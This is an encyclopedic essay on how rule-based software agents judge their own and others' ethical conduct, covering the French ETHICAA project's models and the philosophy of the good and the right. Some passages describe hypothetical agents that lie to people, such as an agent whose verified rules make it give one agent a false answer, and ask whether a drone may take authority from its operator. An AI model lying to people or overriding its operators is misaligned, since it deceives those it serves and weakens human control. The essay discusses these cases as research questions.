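# How artificial agents judge their own and each other's conduct

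## What it means for an agent to judge conduct

Ethical judgment by artificial agents is a topic in multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that act on their own and interact with one another. Such a program may have an explicit ethics, a store of values, rules and principles that it consults when it reasons. It can use this ethics both to choose its own actions and to assess those of other agents. The best-known models that cover both uses came from French laboratories in the 2010s and often used an example from finance.

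Suppose an agent trades shares for a fund with an environmental policy and must decide whether to deal with another trading agent. On the simulated exchange that Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier built for an experiment in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, agents can see the date of every order, the trader's name, whether it is buying or selling, the asset, the volume and the price, but not the reason for the order. The other agent sells shares in EDF, the French electricity company, which produces nuclear energy. Its owner may object to nuclear power. But the order would look the same if the agent had no values and sold because the average price over the last twenty minutes had fallen below the average over the last forty, as the simulation's purely speculative agents do.

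Inaction is also hard to interpret. One ethical agent in the experiment held the same number of EDF shares from start to finish because it classed both buying and selling them as immoral, and its principles ruled out immoral trades. An observer who saw only its portfolio would have taken it for a steady investor in nuclear power.

In that experiment, the agents' ethics guided only their own trades. Cointe and colleagues left the judgment of other agents to future work, which they thought could be used by an authority that monitors a market or a hedge fund that cooperates only with agents that trade ethically. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) took up the problem that a trading agent may follow the principles of responsible investment but be unable to tell whether other agents do.

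### Agents and the tools for programming them

*Architectures for Ethical Autonomous Agents* (Bonnet, 2016) uses Wooldridge and Jennings's simple definition of an agent as a computer system that acts by itself in some environment to reach the goals it was designed for. A program that reads share prices and places orders is an agent, but one that only charts the prices is not, because it does nothing to the market. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) defines a multi-agent system as a set of agents that interact in a shared environment and may form an organisation. In the market example, the traders are the agents, and the order book, which matches offers to buy and sell, is part of the environment.

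Most of the agents in the French work are BDI agents, which means that their programs keep separate records of beliefs, desires and intentions. These psychological-sounding terms name components of software. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain them with an air-traffic system that was then being tested at Sydney airport. Its beliefs are its information about the world, such as a wind estimate based on reports from a few aircraft, and can be stored in a database or as a set of logical expressions. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway, and they may conflict. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. Rao and Georgeff argue that the system needs to store intentions because it does not have time to reconsider everything at each step. It must still reconsider sometimes,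 because a change in the wind can make its plan unworkable.

JaCaMo is a platform for programming whole systems of this kind. It combines three older tools: Jason for the agents, CArtAgO for the shared environment and Moise for the organisation (*Multi-agent oriented programming with JaCaMo*). In the asset-management experiment, Cointe and colleagues wrote the traders in Jason and built the marketplace from CArtAgO components. Moise would apply if the traders belonged to an organisation with roles and duties, such as a brokerage.

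Answer set programming works at a smaller scale. The programmer writes down facts and rules, and a solver, which is a general-purpose search program, finds the sets of facts that are consistent with them. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, used it to demonstrate their model of judgment on characters from the Robin Hood legend. The facts state that Paul is poor and Robin Hood is not. One rule classes giving as generous. Another reads:

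`moral(robin_hood,A,X,B) :- generous(A,X,B), poor(B), action(X).`

The part to the left of `:-` holds whenever everything to the right holds. So by Robin Hood's morals, any generous action X that an agent A does to a poor agent B is moral, and the solver derives that giving to Paul is moral for Robin Hood.

Rules can also put "not" in front of a statement, which means that the solver has failed to derive it. If an agent has acted and the solver cannot derive that it is ethical, the 2016 program classifies it as unethical. A gap in the judge's rules or beliefs therefore counts against the agent being judged.

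### Judgment, and the words "moral" and "ethical"

Cointe and colleagues define judgment as "the faculty of distinguishing the most satisfying option in a situation" according to a set of ethical principles, for oneself or for someone else. This definition suits an agent that still has a choice to make. When an agent judges a stranger's trade, the choice has already been made, so the paper's other definition fits better. It describes judgment as an evaluation of whether actions conform to given values, moral rules, principles and preferences. The model connects the two definitions by having the judge work out which actions its ethics would select in the situation and then check whether the observed action is among them.

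The paper also uses "moral" and "ethical" in technical senses. An action is *moral* if it passes the agent's theory of the good, its account of what is good or bad. It is *ethical*, or *rightful*, if the agent's theory of the right selects it, taking into account what the agent wants and is able to do as well as what is moral. An action can therefore be rightful without being moral. Cointe and colleagues note that some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may take an apple from a supermarket, even though stealing is immoral. An action can also be moral without being rightful, because the agent may not want to do it or may be unable to.

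"Unethical" is a much milder word here than in ordinary speech. In an example from the 2018 report by Boissier and colleagues, Robin Hood can either give money to a poor peasant or court Marian, and he desires both. A moral rule favours the gift, and no rule counts against courting. Courting Marian is still unethical because the gift is possible and better supported. According to the report, courting would become ethical if the gift were impossible. Strictly, Robin Hood would then need a second, weaker principle, since his only one requires the action to be moral under some rule. A judge that applied this vocabulary to the market would condemn a harmless trade whenever it thought a better one was available, so anyone reading its verdicts needs to know that "unethical" may mean only that the judge would have chosen a different action.

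### Norms, forecasts and penalties

Judging another agent is different from checking that it obeys the rules. In multi-agent systems, a norm is an obligation or permission that an organisation sets for its members. For example, an exchange might forbid spoofing, in which a trader places orders it intends to cancel in order to mislead others about demand. To check compliance, an inspector needs the text of the norm and a record of the orders, and two competent inspectors with the same record should agree.

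A moral rule assigns a valuation, such as moral or immoral, to an action or a value in a given situation, and it may belong to a single person. Cointe and colleagues separate morals from law because morals have no officials, written rules or explicit penalties. A fund whose policy excludes the defence sector may judge it immoral to buy an arms maker's shares, while the exchange treats the purchase as ordinary business. A second fund may disagree with the first without either being mistaken.

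The border is less clear in practice. The paper's examples of moral rules include an article of the French code of medical ethics and a passage from an American code for journalists, both written texts issued by professional bodies. Adopting such a text as a moral rule changes its role in the agent's decision. The agent cannot break a norm that the programmer builds in as a hard constraint, but its ethical principles may allow it to act against a moral rule, which is one input among several.

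Judging conduct also differs from predicting it. The speculative agents in the market simulation buy when a price is rising and sell when it is falling, and they reverse the rule when the price moves more than two standard deviations from its recent average. Anyone who knows this can forecast their trades fairly well without knowing whether the trades are moral. A judge may also class a purchase as immoral and have no idea what the buyer will do next. Repeated verdicts can still give some reason to expect similar conduct in future, which is how *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* derives trust from judgment.

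In these models, a verdict is only a belief that the judge adds to its other beliefs. Cointe and colleagues mention collaborating and punishing as two things an agent might want a verdict for, but either would be a further action with its own drawbacks and moral standing. Boissier and colleagues treat judging as an action too, so an agent's ethics may cover it. For example, a rule could class it as bad to judge another agent on too few observations.

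### The case for explicit ethics

Programmers had given agents some form of ethics before 2016, but Cointe and colleagues argued that these methods left an agent unable to deal with the ethics of others. In one method, programmers analyse in advance every situation the agent may meet and code a restriction for each. Cointe and colleagues give the example of an armed drone with military rules of engagement built in. Bonnet reproduces a procedure of this type by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in which the laws of war are conditions inside the same loop that selects targets, holds fire and replans the mission. Bonnet objects that such an agent cannot distinguish its ethics from its operating procedures.

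This creates a problem for judgment. Suppose one programmer has blocked purchases of nuclear shares and another has blocked purchases of shares in firms that test on animals. Neither program contains a statement of the value behind the block. Cointe and colleagues argue that this leaves nothing to compare, and so no way to measure how close the two ethics are.

The other method they criticise is casuistry, in which a program infers ethical rules from a large set of cases that experts have already judged. The method can be applied in any field, but experts still have to describe many situations, and the program may fit the cases too closely or too loosely to behave well in new ones. It also reasons from the similarity between cases rather than deducing from stated principles, so it too offers little that a second agent could inspect. Bonnet is slightly more favourable in slides from the same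 year, saying that this approach explicitly represents some ethical principles, though not all ethical concepts. Boissier and colleagues see a related problem with agents that maximise a numerical reward. An observer can see from the policy which action the agent takes in each state, but can find no reason for the action beyond the reward.

Two other approaches came closer to what Cointe and colleagues wanted. Some researchers had translated single principles, such as Kant's categorical imperative, into logic programs, which could judge an option only by that one principle. Others had built agents with explicit beliefs, desires and norms that could justify their decisions, but these agents did not reason about other agents' ethics. In their 2016 paper, Cointe and colleagues therefore called for an explicit representation of values, rules, principles and preferences, and an explicit judgment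 process in which an agent can replace its own ethics with another agent's. They also expected this to let people who are not specialists in artificial intelligence configure such agents and talk with them.

The argument is sound for comparing one ethics with another, where both have to be open to inspection, but it proves less about judging conduct. The fund's agent can test a stranger's trades against its own explicit policy even if the stranger's program is opaque, because only the judge's standard has to be explicit. The 2016 model also left the missing measure of closeness, a degree of similarity between two ethics, to future work. Bonnet acknowledges that the explicit approach is time-consuming and that a complete formal account of values is still lacking.

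Learned agents have since become the usual kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on trained models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

### Standard, knowledge and use

Cointe and colleagues stress that a verdict in their 2016 model is always relative to the beliefs, rules and vocabulary used to reach it. Robin Hood judges Little John's gift of money to Peter unethical because he does not believe that Peter is poor. When the programmers replace Robin Hood's beliefs with Little John's, which include the belief that Peter is poor, Robin Hood judges the same gift ethical.

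The fund's agent is in a similar position with the sale of EDF shares. It has to decide whether to judge the sale by its own policy, the seller's, or a standard the whole market has agreed on. It also has to decide what knowledge to base the judgment on, since it knows the orders but not the beliefs and desires that produced them. The answers depend partly on what it will use the judgment for. If the judgment is mistaken, turning down one trade does little harm, but reporting the seller to the market authority or permanently refusing its business could do real harm to an owner whose agent had followed its own ethics throughout.

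## The French research programme of the 2010s

The judgment model of Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier came out of ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), a project that the French National Research Agency funded under the reference ANR-13-CORD-0006. According to ETHICAA's *French National Research Agency Funding*, the project started on 2 January 2014 and lasted 55 months, until the summer of 2018. Grégory Bonnet, a computer scientist at Caen, coordinated it. In *CONTINT*, his summary for the agency, he promised a framework and recommendations for designing systems of artificial agents that regulate themselves according to the context and the ethical conflicts they meet.

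Some ETHICAA members had worked on the subject before the grant. In January 2013, Olivier Boissier of the École des Mines de Saint-Étienne and Catherine Tessier of Onera, the French aerospace research centre, prepared a set of articles on ethics for the bulletin of the French artificial intelligence association (AFIA). In its editorial, AFIA (2013) asked how to reconcile the autonomy of a program or robot with social concerns such as the protection of personal data. Tessier and another ETHICAA member, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, also sat on CERNA, a French commission on research ethics in the digital sciences, which published a report on the ethics of robotics research in November 2014. CERNA's recommendations were for the people who build robots, while ETHICAA wanted to put some of the ethical reasoning into the machines.

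Six partners took part. The table gives the twenty members who signed the project's first paper, and the field that each partner brought.

| Partner | Members in 2014 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| GREYC, Caen | Bonnet, Mermet, Simon | Artificial intelligence |
| Institut Henri Fayol, Saint-Étienne | Boissier, Jaillon, Picard, Zimmermann | Artificial intelligence |
| LIP6, Paris | Bourgne, Ganascia | Artificial intelligence |
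| Onera | Tessier | Artificial intelligence |
| Institut Mines-Télécom | Chardel, Reber, de Swarte, Voyer | Ethics and social sciences |
| Ardans, a private company | Belloni, Berger, Besson, Cotton, Evreux, Vexler | Knowledge engineering |

Three doctoral students who did much of the later modelling, Nicolas Cointe, Fiona Berreby and Vincent Bonnemains, are not on this list.

### Four kinds of ethical conflict

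The first paper was *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014). The team revised it for a workshop in Texas the following January as *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015). In both papers, the team criticised earlier work. When designers hard-wire rules, it is difficult for the agent to recognise when a rule applies. The laws of war, for example, require a robot to tell combatants from civilians, and the features that distinguish them depend heavily on context. Earlier agents that reasoned about ethics each used a single kind of theory, based on norms, rights or consequences. Other tools explained a dilemma to a human user but gave the machine no way to handle it. Belloni and colleagues' central question was therefore "how to implement ethical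 behaviors that can vary under different circumstances?"

The papers distinguish four situations in which an ethical conflict can arise, and note that the situations can overlap. They also describe four cases without matching them to the situations one by one, but each case illustrates one of the situations fairly well.

A single agent can face a conflict when its rules are inconsistent. For example, an autonomous car is on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic when another car charges at it. Changing lane may cause an accident, but if the autonomous car stays where it is, the other driver causes one. Weighing the probable harms may not settle the choice, because the car's model of the situation may be too incomplete to separate the options, or the calculation may end in a tie. A sum of harms also leaves out the fact that the car would be responsible for only one of the accidents. Such an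 agent needs more than one principle, a way to detect when they disagree, and a way to take its own responsibility into account.

A conflict can also arise between an agent and the system it belongs to. For example, a scheduling assistant negotiates a three-person meeting with the other participants' assistants. Its user is unavailable at a certain time and is willing to tell one participant why, but not the other. The assistant has to weigh its user's privacy against the group's interest in reaching an agreement, so it needs criteria beyond its user's welfare. Belloni and colleagues ask whether the assistant may lie, but they do not answer the question.

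The third situation is a disagreement between an agent and its human operator or user. For example, a failing drone has to crash either on an outpost where the operator's relatives are or on a small village. The operator can choose the site, leave the choice to the drone, or overrule the drone's choice, and may have personal reasons that the drone has no information about. The agent has to keep track of who has authority over the decision. The papers leave open whether it should explain the conflict and negotiate, and whether it may ever take authority away from the operator.

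The last situation is a conflict between several agents, some of them human. An artificial agent monitors a diabetic patient and reports to a physician. The patient tells the agent that he wants to eat sweets for once. The agent has to weigh the patient's dignity, meaning his right to behave as he wants, against the purpose its designers built it for. It could report him to the physician, lie for him, or lie for him and also warn him.

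Belloni and colleagues hold that there is no right way to manage any of these conflicts. An agent may delay the decision, hand it to another agent, give up a goal or look for new information. If it has to decide, it should assess the arguments and values at stake. The project would therefore need ways to represent several ethical principles, detect conflicts between them and combine them in a decision. In 2014 the team planned to measure the project's success by the share of known conflicts that a system detected, how far the system strayed from its goal, which principles it broke, and how well human experts thought it explained itself.

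### How judging others became part of the problem

All four cases involve a human being, and none requires one artificial agent to assess the ethics of another. The 2014 paper's account of conflict management does not mention judging others. The 2015 version adds one sentence on it, which borrows the philosopher Michel Meyer's idea that the ability to judge one's own decisions and those of others is the basis of all ethical systems.

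In their May 2015 roadmap for the project, Boissier and colleagues settled for an "ethically competent" agent, which must weigh explicit values against the interests that come with its job. It must also be able to justify the result, so that another agent can judge whether it was ethical. They thought it impossible to build an "ethically neutral" agent, whose moral duties alone would determine its behaviour, because every artificial agent has a job, in finance, medicine or war, and the interests of that job can conflict with moral duty.

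The roadmap sets out what such an agent should do. As an individual, it should represent its own ethics and another agent's, check whether the other agent's behaviour follows that agent's ethics, judge those ethics by comparing them with its own, and use the judgment in its decisions. As a member of a group, it should help build a collective ethics, judge other agents by it, and arbitrate between the collective ethics and its own.

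### The strands of work

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier studied how agents judge each other. At LIP6, Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Ganascia wrote ethical principles as logic programs. At Onera, Bonnemains, Claire Saurel and Tessier formalised dilemmas so that a program could compare what different ethical theories imply about them.

Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon worked on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design has a stated property. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which applies to an agent whose designers have specified its variables, goals and plans in a language called GDT4MAS. The property to prove is an invariant, a formula that must stay true whatever the agent does. Each moral rule limits the values a variable may take in a given context, and a priority order decides between two rules that clash. A theorem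 prover then tries to show that the specified behaviour never breaks the resulting formula. In one example, agent C has to tell agents A and B why a meeting date does not suit it. One rule requires the true answer, and another, with higher priority, forbids hurtful answers. The truth would hurt A but not B, so the invariant requires C to tell B the truth and give A a false answer that will not hurt. A successful proof shows that C follows its designers' ranking, here by lying to A, but not that the ranking is good. A failed proof shows very little, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists. The translation handled only two moral rules at a time. The method also needs the agent's full specification, so a trading agent could not use it to judge a stranger whose orders are all it can see.

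The same report covers two further techniques. The first uses Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and transitions in which tokens mark what currently holds. Boissier and colleagues treat a value as a resource that an event can use up, and test this on the trolley dilemmas that the Institut Henri Fayol used to introduce the project on its website. In one dilemma, pushing a heavy man off a footbridge would stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. The push uses up the value "Thou shalt not kill". If the agent does nothing, the trolley's movement uses up "Minimize casualties" instead. In the other dilemma, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the model, switching uses up neither value, because the death is a consequence of the action and not the action itself. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller who counted consequences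 would attach the ban on killing to the switch as well. The result therefore depends on the moral theory the modeller chooses beforehand.

The other technique, formal argumentation, produced an answer for the case of the diabetic patient. The program builds arguments for and against each action, works out which arguments defeat which, and accepts a set that can counter the arguments against it. If the patient asks for secrecy and eats the sweets, the agent informs the physician and makes no promise to the patient. If he asks for secrecy but eats none, the agent may promise secrecy and stay silent, inform the physician without promising anything, or do neither. In both situations the model rules out promising secrecy and then informing the physician, because that would be dishonest. The answer about the sweets depends largely on the modellers' premise that privacy is important only when the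 patient is not endangering his health.

Researchers outside the project had a chance to discuss this work at the first workshop on Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents, held in The Hague on 30 August 2016 alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Bonnet and Tessier organised it with colleagues from Delft and the University of Washington, and accepted nine of the ten papers submitted. Cointe and colleagues presented their asset-management experiment there, and Dogan, Chatila and colleagues (2016), in *Ethics in the Design of Automated Vehicles*, described a separate project on self-driving cars. In the *Preface* to the proceedings, Bonnet, Harbers and colleagues asked whether an agent should trust or cooperate with one that has different ethical principles or values. None of the four cases had raised this question.

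### The last reports and the later projects

The 2017 report ends by comparing four models: verification, Petri nets, argumentation and the judgment process. Boissier and colleagues considered the judgment process the most complete, since the other models tend to merge concepts that it keeps separate. However, it lacked an account of authority between agents and a value system, which ranks values by their importance in a given context. Only the Petri nets dealt with several agents at once, and they could assign responsibility to the agent with authority over a decision even when a different agent carried it out. The comparison deserves some caution because Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, who were among the report's main authors, were assessing their own model, and because they compared the models by the concepts each one contains, not by the measures of success planned in 2014.

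Cointe finished his doctoral thesis the same year. A diagram from it, which Bonnet (2023) reproduces in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, includes emotions and cultural influences alongside the model's values, rules and principles. According to a note on the diagram, judging others can rely on a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others.

In July 2018 the project also published a white paper in French, *Éthique et agents autonomes* (ETHICAA, 2018), which it describes as a synthesis of its results for researchers, developers and the general public. Its last technical report, *Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018), came out the same month and extends the work to groups. In one part, an agent bases its trust in others on its judgments of them, so that it can choose partners whose ethics is close to its own. The other part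 uses game theory to study how agents with values such as liberty or altruism form coalitions.

Boissier and colleagues concede that they treated the two parts independently. An agent could select ethical partners or follow an ethical procedure for forming a group, but no model yet combined the two. They name this as the main task for future work. Their conclusion also lists no method for an agent to arbitrate between its own ethics and its group's, although the roadmap had called for one. The report illustrates the difficulty with Friar Tuck, who thinks all stealing is immoral but joins the Merry Men, who steal from the rich. It raises the questions of whether he might make an exception to his rule and whether the band might revise its ethics as new members arrive.

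After the project ended, Bourgne and Ganascia continued the logic-based work at LIP6 with Camilo Sarmiento, focusing more closely on what it means for an action to cause an outcome. Bonnet was still teaching the judgment model in a 2023 lecture. By then it included values and moral rules that could refer to the expected result of an action. He described a programmed ethics as a simulation and said that calling an agent ethical means that an outside human observer can judge its decisions to be ethical. In the 2015 roadmap, the observer had been another agent.

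Boissier helped bring the model into machine learning. LIRIS, a computing laboratory in Lyon, lists papers he wrote with Rémy Chaput, Jérémy Duval, Mathieu Guillermin and Salima Hassas on combining symbolic judging agents with learning agents. Bonnet's lecture had criticised deep learning for lacking explicit ethical concepts. In this design, the judging agents supply those concepts from outside the learning agents. *Projet ANR Acceler-AI* (Chaput, 2023) presents a later project, funded by the same national agency, that returns to the question of how an ethics should change. The project aims to let an ethics develop over the long life of a system in which people with different values take part, while keeping the system reliable enough for them to accept it.

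## The good and the right as separate parts of an ethics

The French models build an agent's ethics from a theory of the good and a theory of the right. Both terms come from moral philosophy, and Cointe and colleagues cite Mark Timmons's textbook *Moral Theory* (2012) for them. Philosophers have long separated the good from the right, but they draw the line in a different place from the modellers, and some doubt that the two can be kept apart.

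### Right acts and good things

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) used "right" for acts that a person morally ought to do and "good" for things worth having for their own sake. The main goods he listed were virtue, knowledge and, with some limits, pleasure.

Ross denied that anyone could work out which act is right just by adding up the good each would produce. Suppose a woman could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom she has promised nothing. He was sure she should keep the promise. If acts were right only because they produced the most good, she would have no reason to prefer either.

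In his account the promise matters because it creates a *prima facie duty*, meaning that keeping it would be a duty if nothing else of moral significance were involved. His list of these duties includes keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning services and not injuring others. The duties can conflict, and he offered no formula for resolving such conflicts. A person has to study the situation and form an opinion about which duty is more pressing. Someone who has agreed to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to help the victims of an accident, because the duty to relieve distress is more urgent in that case.

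Ross also separated the right act from the good motive. In his example, a man pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences of not paying. He does the right act, but his doing it is not morally good. Ross argued that duty must concern acts alone, because nobody can summon a motive at will and nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do. Crisp, in *The Right and the Morally Good*, objects that some people already have the good motive, and Ross has not shown that they lack a duty to act from it. In the French use of "moral", by contrast, the values and rules that make an action moral need not mention motives.

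In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) used the good and the right to classify whole theories. A *teleological* theory defines the good independently of the right, then defines the right as whatever produces the most good. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, is the standard example. If pleasure is the only good, one can recognise and rank pleasures without any view about how people ought to behave, and the right act is the one that yields the most pleasure overall. Rawls warned that a theory can easily lose this independence. If a utilitarian also counts a fair distribution of pleasure as a good, the theory no longer has a separate account of the good, because fairness belongs to the right as people ordinarily understand it.

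Rawls called a theory *deontological* if it either gives no account of the good independent of the right or denies that acting rightly means maximising the good. Under his own theory of justice, which is deontological, a person who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, because it depends on breaking a principle of justice. A utilitarian would have to weigh the enjoyment against the victims' loss, but Rawls gave it no value. Deontologists in this sense still care about consequences, and Rawls thought a theory that ignored them would be "irrational, crazy".

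Virtue ethics fits the scheme less neatly. Boissier and colleagues describe it as the view that an agent is ethical if it acts and thinks according to values such as wisdom, bravery and justice. Virtue ethics starts from good character and explains right action as what a person of good character would do. Rawls believed the reverse, that the idea of a morally worthy person derives from the ideas of the right and the good. Boissier and colleagues also mention a difficulty, citing Plato, that two opposite actions may each promote a different virtue.

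### One apple, several principles

Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. The theft is immoral by the theory of the good, but a theory of the right may still class it as acceptable, depending on the principle it uses. Two very simple principles from elsewhere in the paper give opposite answers here, even though both start from the same belief that stealing is immoral. Under the first, the agent does any possible action that a moral rule or a desire favours, so the orphan takes the apple. Under the second, the agent avoids any action that a moral rule forbids, so the orphan goes hungry.

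The doctrine of double effect, which Cointe and colleagues credit to Thomas Aquinas, is a more elaborate theory of the right. It deals with acts that have both a good and a bad effect, and it permits them only if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, and cannot obtain the good effect without the bad.
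3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. The agent has a reason for allowing the bad effect that is grave enough in proportion to it.

A doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, foreseeing that it may shorten the patient's life, can meet all four conditions. A doctor who gives the same dose to end the pain by ending the patient's life fails the second and third. The doctrine depends on a theory of the good to determine whether pain or death is bad, and how bad, so it can be only one part of an ethics.

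The doctrine is less helpful to the orphan. If stealing is bad in itself, the theft fails the first condition, however hungry the child is. The theft might pass if someone instead described the act as picking up food, which is neither good nor bad in itself, and treated the shop's loss as a side effect. So the verdict depends on both the doctrine and how the theory of the good describes the act.

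### Where the French models put the border

Ross would have objected to the first step of the apple example, because he thought the wrongness of stealing was a matter of what people ought to do and so belonged to the right. He connected it with the duty not to injure others, which he considered stricter than the duty to do them good. He wrote that people would not generally think it justifiable to steal from one person to give alms to another. In the French models, "stealing is immoral" and "lying is evil" belong to the theory of the good, because there the good covers anything that a moral rule labels good or bad, including kinds of action.

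The modellers are inconsistent about what belongs to the good and what belongs to the right. In the survey of philosophy that opens their 2016 paper, Cointe and colleagues list virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism as approaches to ethical principles, which belong to the right. When they define their model, they present the same three as styles of moral rule, which belong to the good. Boissier and colleagues cite "Thou shalt not kill" in their discussion of the right, but in the 2016 model "killing a human is immoral" is a moral rule and so belongs to the good.

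Ross's idea of a prima facie duty better describes how the French models separate the good from the right. A moral rule in these models, much like a prima facie duty, counts for or against an action, but other considerations may override it. The agent then uses ethical principles to reach the overall verdict, which Ross left to a person's considered opinion. The theory of the good therefore contains the separate moral considerations, whether they concern values or duties, and the agent uses the theory of the right to decide between them.

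It also decides between morality and the other factors in the choice, which are the agent's desires and abilities and, in the 2017 report, laws. Few philosophers would object to including abilities, since Ross too held that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Including desires is more contentious. Ross thought that an act's benefit to the person who does it has no bearing on whether the act is right. Utilitarians may count the satisfaction of desires as good, but they weigh everyone's desires equally. In the French models, an agent's own desire can be enough to make an action rightful, if the principle in use allows it. "Rightful" there is closer to "what the agent should do, all things considered" than to "morally right".

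Cointe and colleagues represent desires explicitly in their model because they think an agent should be able to distinguish what it wants from what it considers moral, and to explain how it reconciled the two. They object on these grounds to an earlier model in which values matter only as a source of emotions, which then shape the agent's plans.

The main benefit of the French arrangement is that either part can be replaced without changing the other. A judging agent can use a code of medical ethics as its theory of the good, keep its own principles, and assess a physician by the duties of a physician's role. An investment fund could give its trading agent a list of excluded industries as moral rules, and its staff could revise the list every year without changing the principles. The division might therefore make agents easier for non-specialists to configure, as Cointe and colleagues hoped,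 but they did not test this with users.

Separating the good from the right causes a problem when someone compares two agents part by part. Suppose one agent has the moral rule "stealing is immoral" and the principle "avoid whatever a moral rule forbids". Another has no moral rule about stealing, but has the principle "never take what belongs to someone else". The model's definitions allow both designs. Both agents will leave someone else's apple alone, but they would appear to disagree about whether theft is bad and about how to decide what is right if compared this way. The measure of similarity between ethics that Cointe and colleagues planned would have to account for such cases, or it would partly measure programmers' habits.

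### Foot's doubt about good outcomes

The division assumes that one can settle what is good before asking what is right. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), the British philosopher Philippa Foot doubted that one can do this for the goodness of outcomes. She criticized utilitarianism but felt its appeal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, she thought that one of the main reasons for this appeal was the theory's consequentialist element, since it is hard to see how it could ever be right to choose a worse outcome over a better one.

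Foot responded by questioning the word "better". Voorhoeve, who interviewed her, explains that she was wary of assuming that the question "How good is this state of affairs?" makes sense in the abstract. She returned the phrase "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use, which is to describe the kinds of thing a benevolent person should want. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what a benevolent person may want. For example, a surgeon might be able to save five patients by killing a sixth person for the organs. The utilitarian says that one death is a better outcome than five, and challenges the critic to explain why the surgeon should choose the worse outcome. Foot can refuse the challenge. A person who is both just and benevolent does not want the five saved in that way, so there is no moral point of view from which the killing has the better outcome.

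If Foot is right, any ranking of outcomes already contains views about justice, so a theory of the good cannot come before a theory of the right. A hedonist can reply, along the lines Rawls set out, that people can rank pleasures without any standard of right. People also seem able to rank two of Ross's three goods, pleasure and knowledge, without such a standard. The third, virtue, is more doubtful, because being virtuous partly means wanting to do what is right. But the reply does not fully answer Foot's objection, because she could accept that one amount of pleasure is greater than another and still deny that the greater amount makes the whole outcome better when someone obtains it unjustly.

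The French models avoid most of this difficulty because their theory of the good mainly evaluates actions in situations, such as giving money to a poor agent. They also require a weaker kind of independence than the one Foot attacked. The program must determine which actions are moral without using the ethical principles, and it can do that even if whoever wrote the moral rules had justice in mind.

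### Turning duties into rankings

Other philosophers have made an argument that threatens the other half of the division, the theory of the right. To *consequentialise* a moral theory is to construct a form of consequentialism under which the same actions are right and wrong. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe for doing this, which is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the method to a theory on which people must obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The consequentialist version ranks an outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment above one in which the agent breaks some, and requires an act for which no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Lying is still wrong, but now because an available alternative has a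 higher-ranked outcome.

Most people who do this want to keep what attracts them to consequentialism without accepting utilitarianism's uglier verdicts, such as permission to torture an innocent person for a small gain in total pleasure. Turned against the division between the good and the right, their reasoning goes as follows:

1. All that matters about a theory of the right is its verdicts, that is, which acts it classes as right or wrong in each situation.
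2. Those verdicts depend on features of the available acts, such as whether one of them breaks a promise.
3. The outcome of an act includes everything that would be the case if the agent did it, including the fact that the agent had broken a promise.
4. One can therefore rank outcomes by these features so that, in every situation, all the right acts and no others have top-ranked outcomes.
5. The instruction "choose an act with a top-ranked outcome" then gives the same verdicts as the original theory.

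If so, a theory of the good, in the form of a ranking, and one fixed instruction could together replace any collection of ethical principles.

Premise 3 is now a standard way to understand outcomes, and it gives the consequentialist an answer to Ross. If a broken promise is itself bad, the woman who breaks hers does less good than she seemed to. But we can restore Ross's objection by supposing that breaking the promise does enough extra good to make up for this badness. The totals are then equal again, and common sense still favours keeping the promise.

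Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Suppose that Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. By common sense, he should keep his promise. But two broken promises are worse than one, so on a ranking that is the same for everybody, he should break it. Consequentialisers usually respond by letting the ranking vary with the person. They say Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. A bystander has no good reason to rank them that way.

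Permissions need further adjustment. Suppose someone in moderate pain owns two tablets and needs both, while two strangers in similar pain need only one each. Most people think the owner may take the tablets or give them away. One proposal ranks acts twice, first by the welfare of everyone except the agent and then by total welfare with the agent's own share multiplied by ten. It forbids an act only if some alternative ranks higher both times. This correctly permits both choices here, although the number ten is arbitrary. The instruction for using the rankings is now itself a small theory of the right. A French modeller would get the same permission by writing a principle that refers to the agent's desires.

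The method does not work at all for some theories. Brown argues that consequentialism has to meet three conditions (agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance), and that each is violated by some familiar kinds of moral theory. Agent neutrality excludes the ranking that belongs to Abe alone. The condition about dilemmas also matters for the French models. A complete ranking of a limited set of options puts at least one at the top, so at least one is right. The trading agent classed both buying and selling EDF shares as immoral, and avoided acting immorally by holding the ones it had. If it had classed holding them as immoral too, and its only principle was to avoid whatever a moral rule forbids, every option would have been wrong, which no ranking can reproduce.

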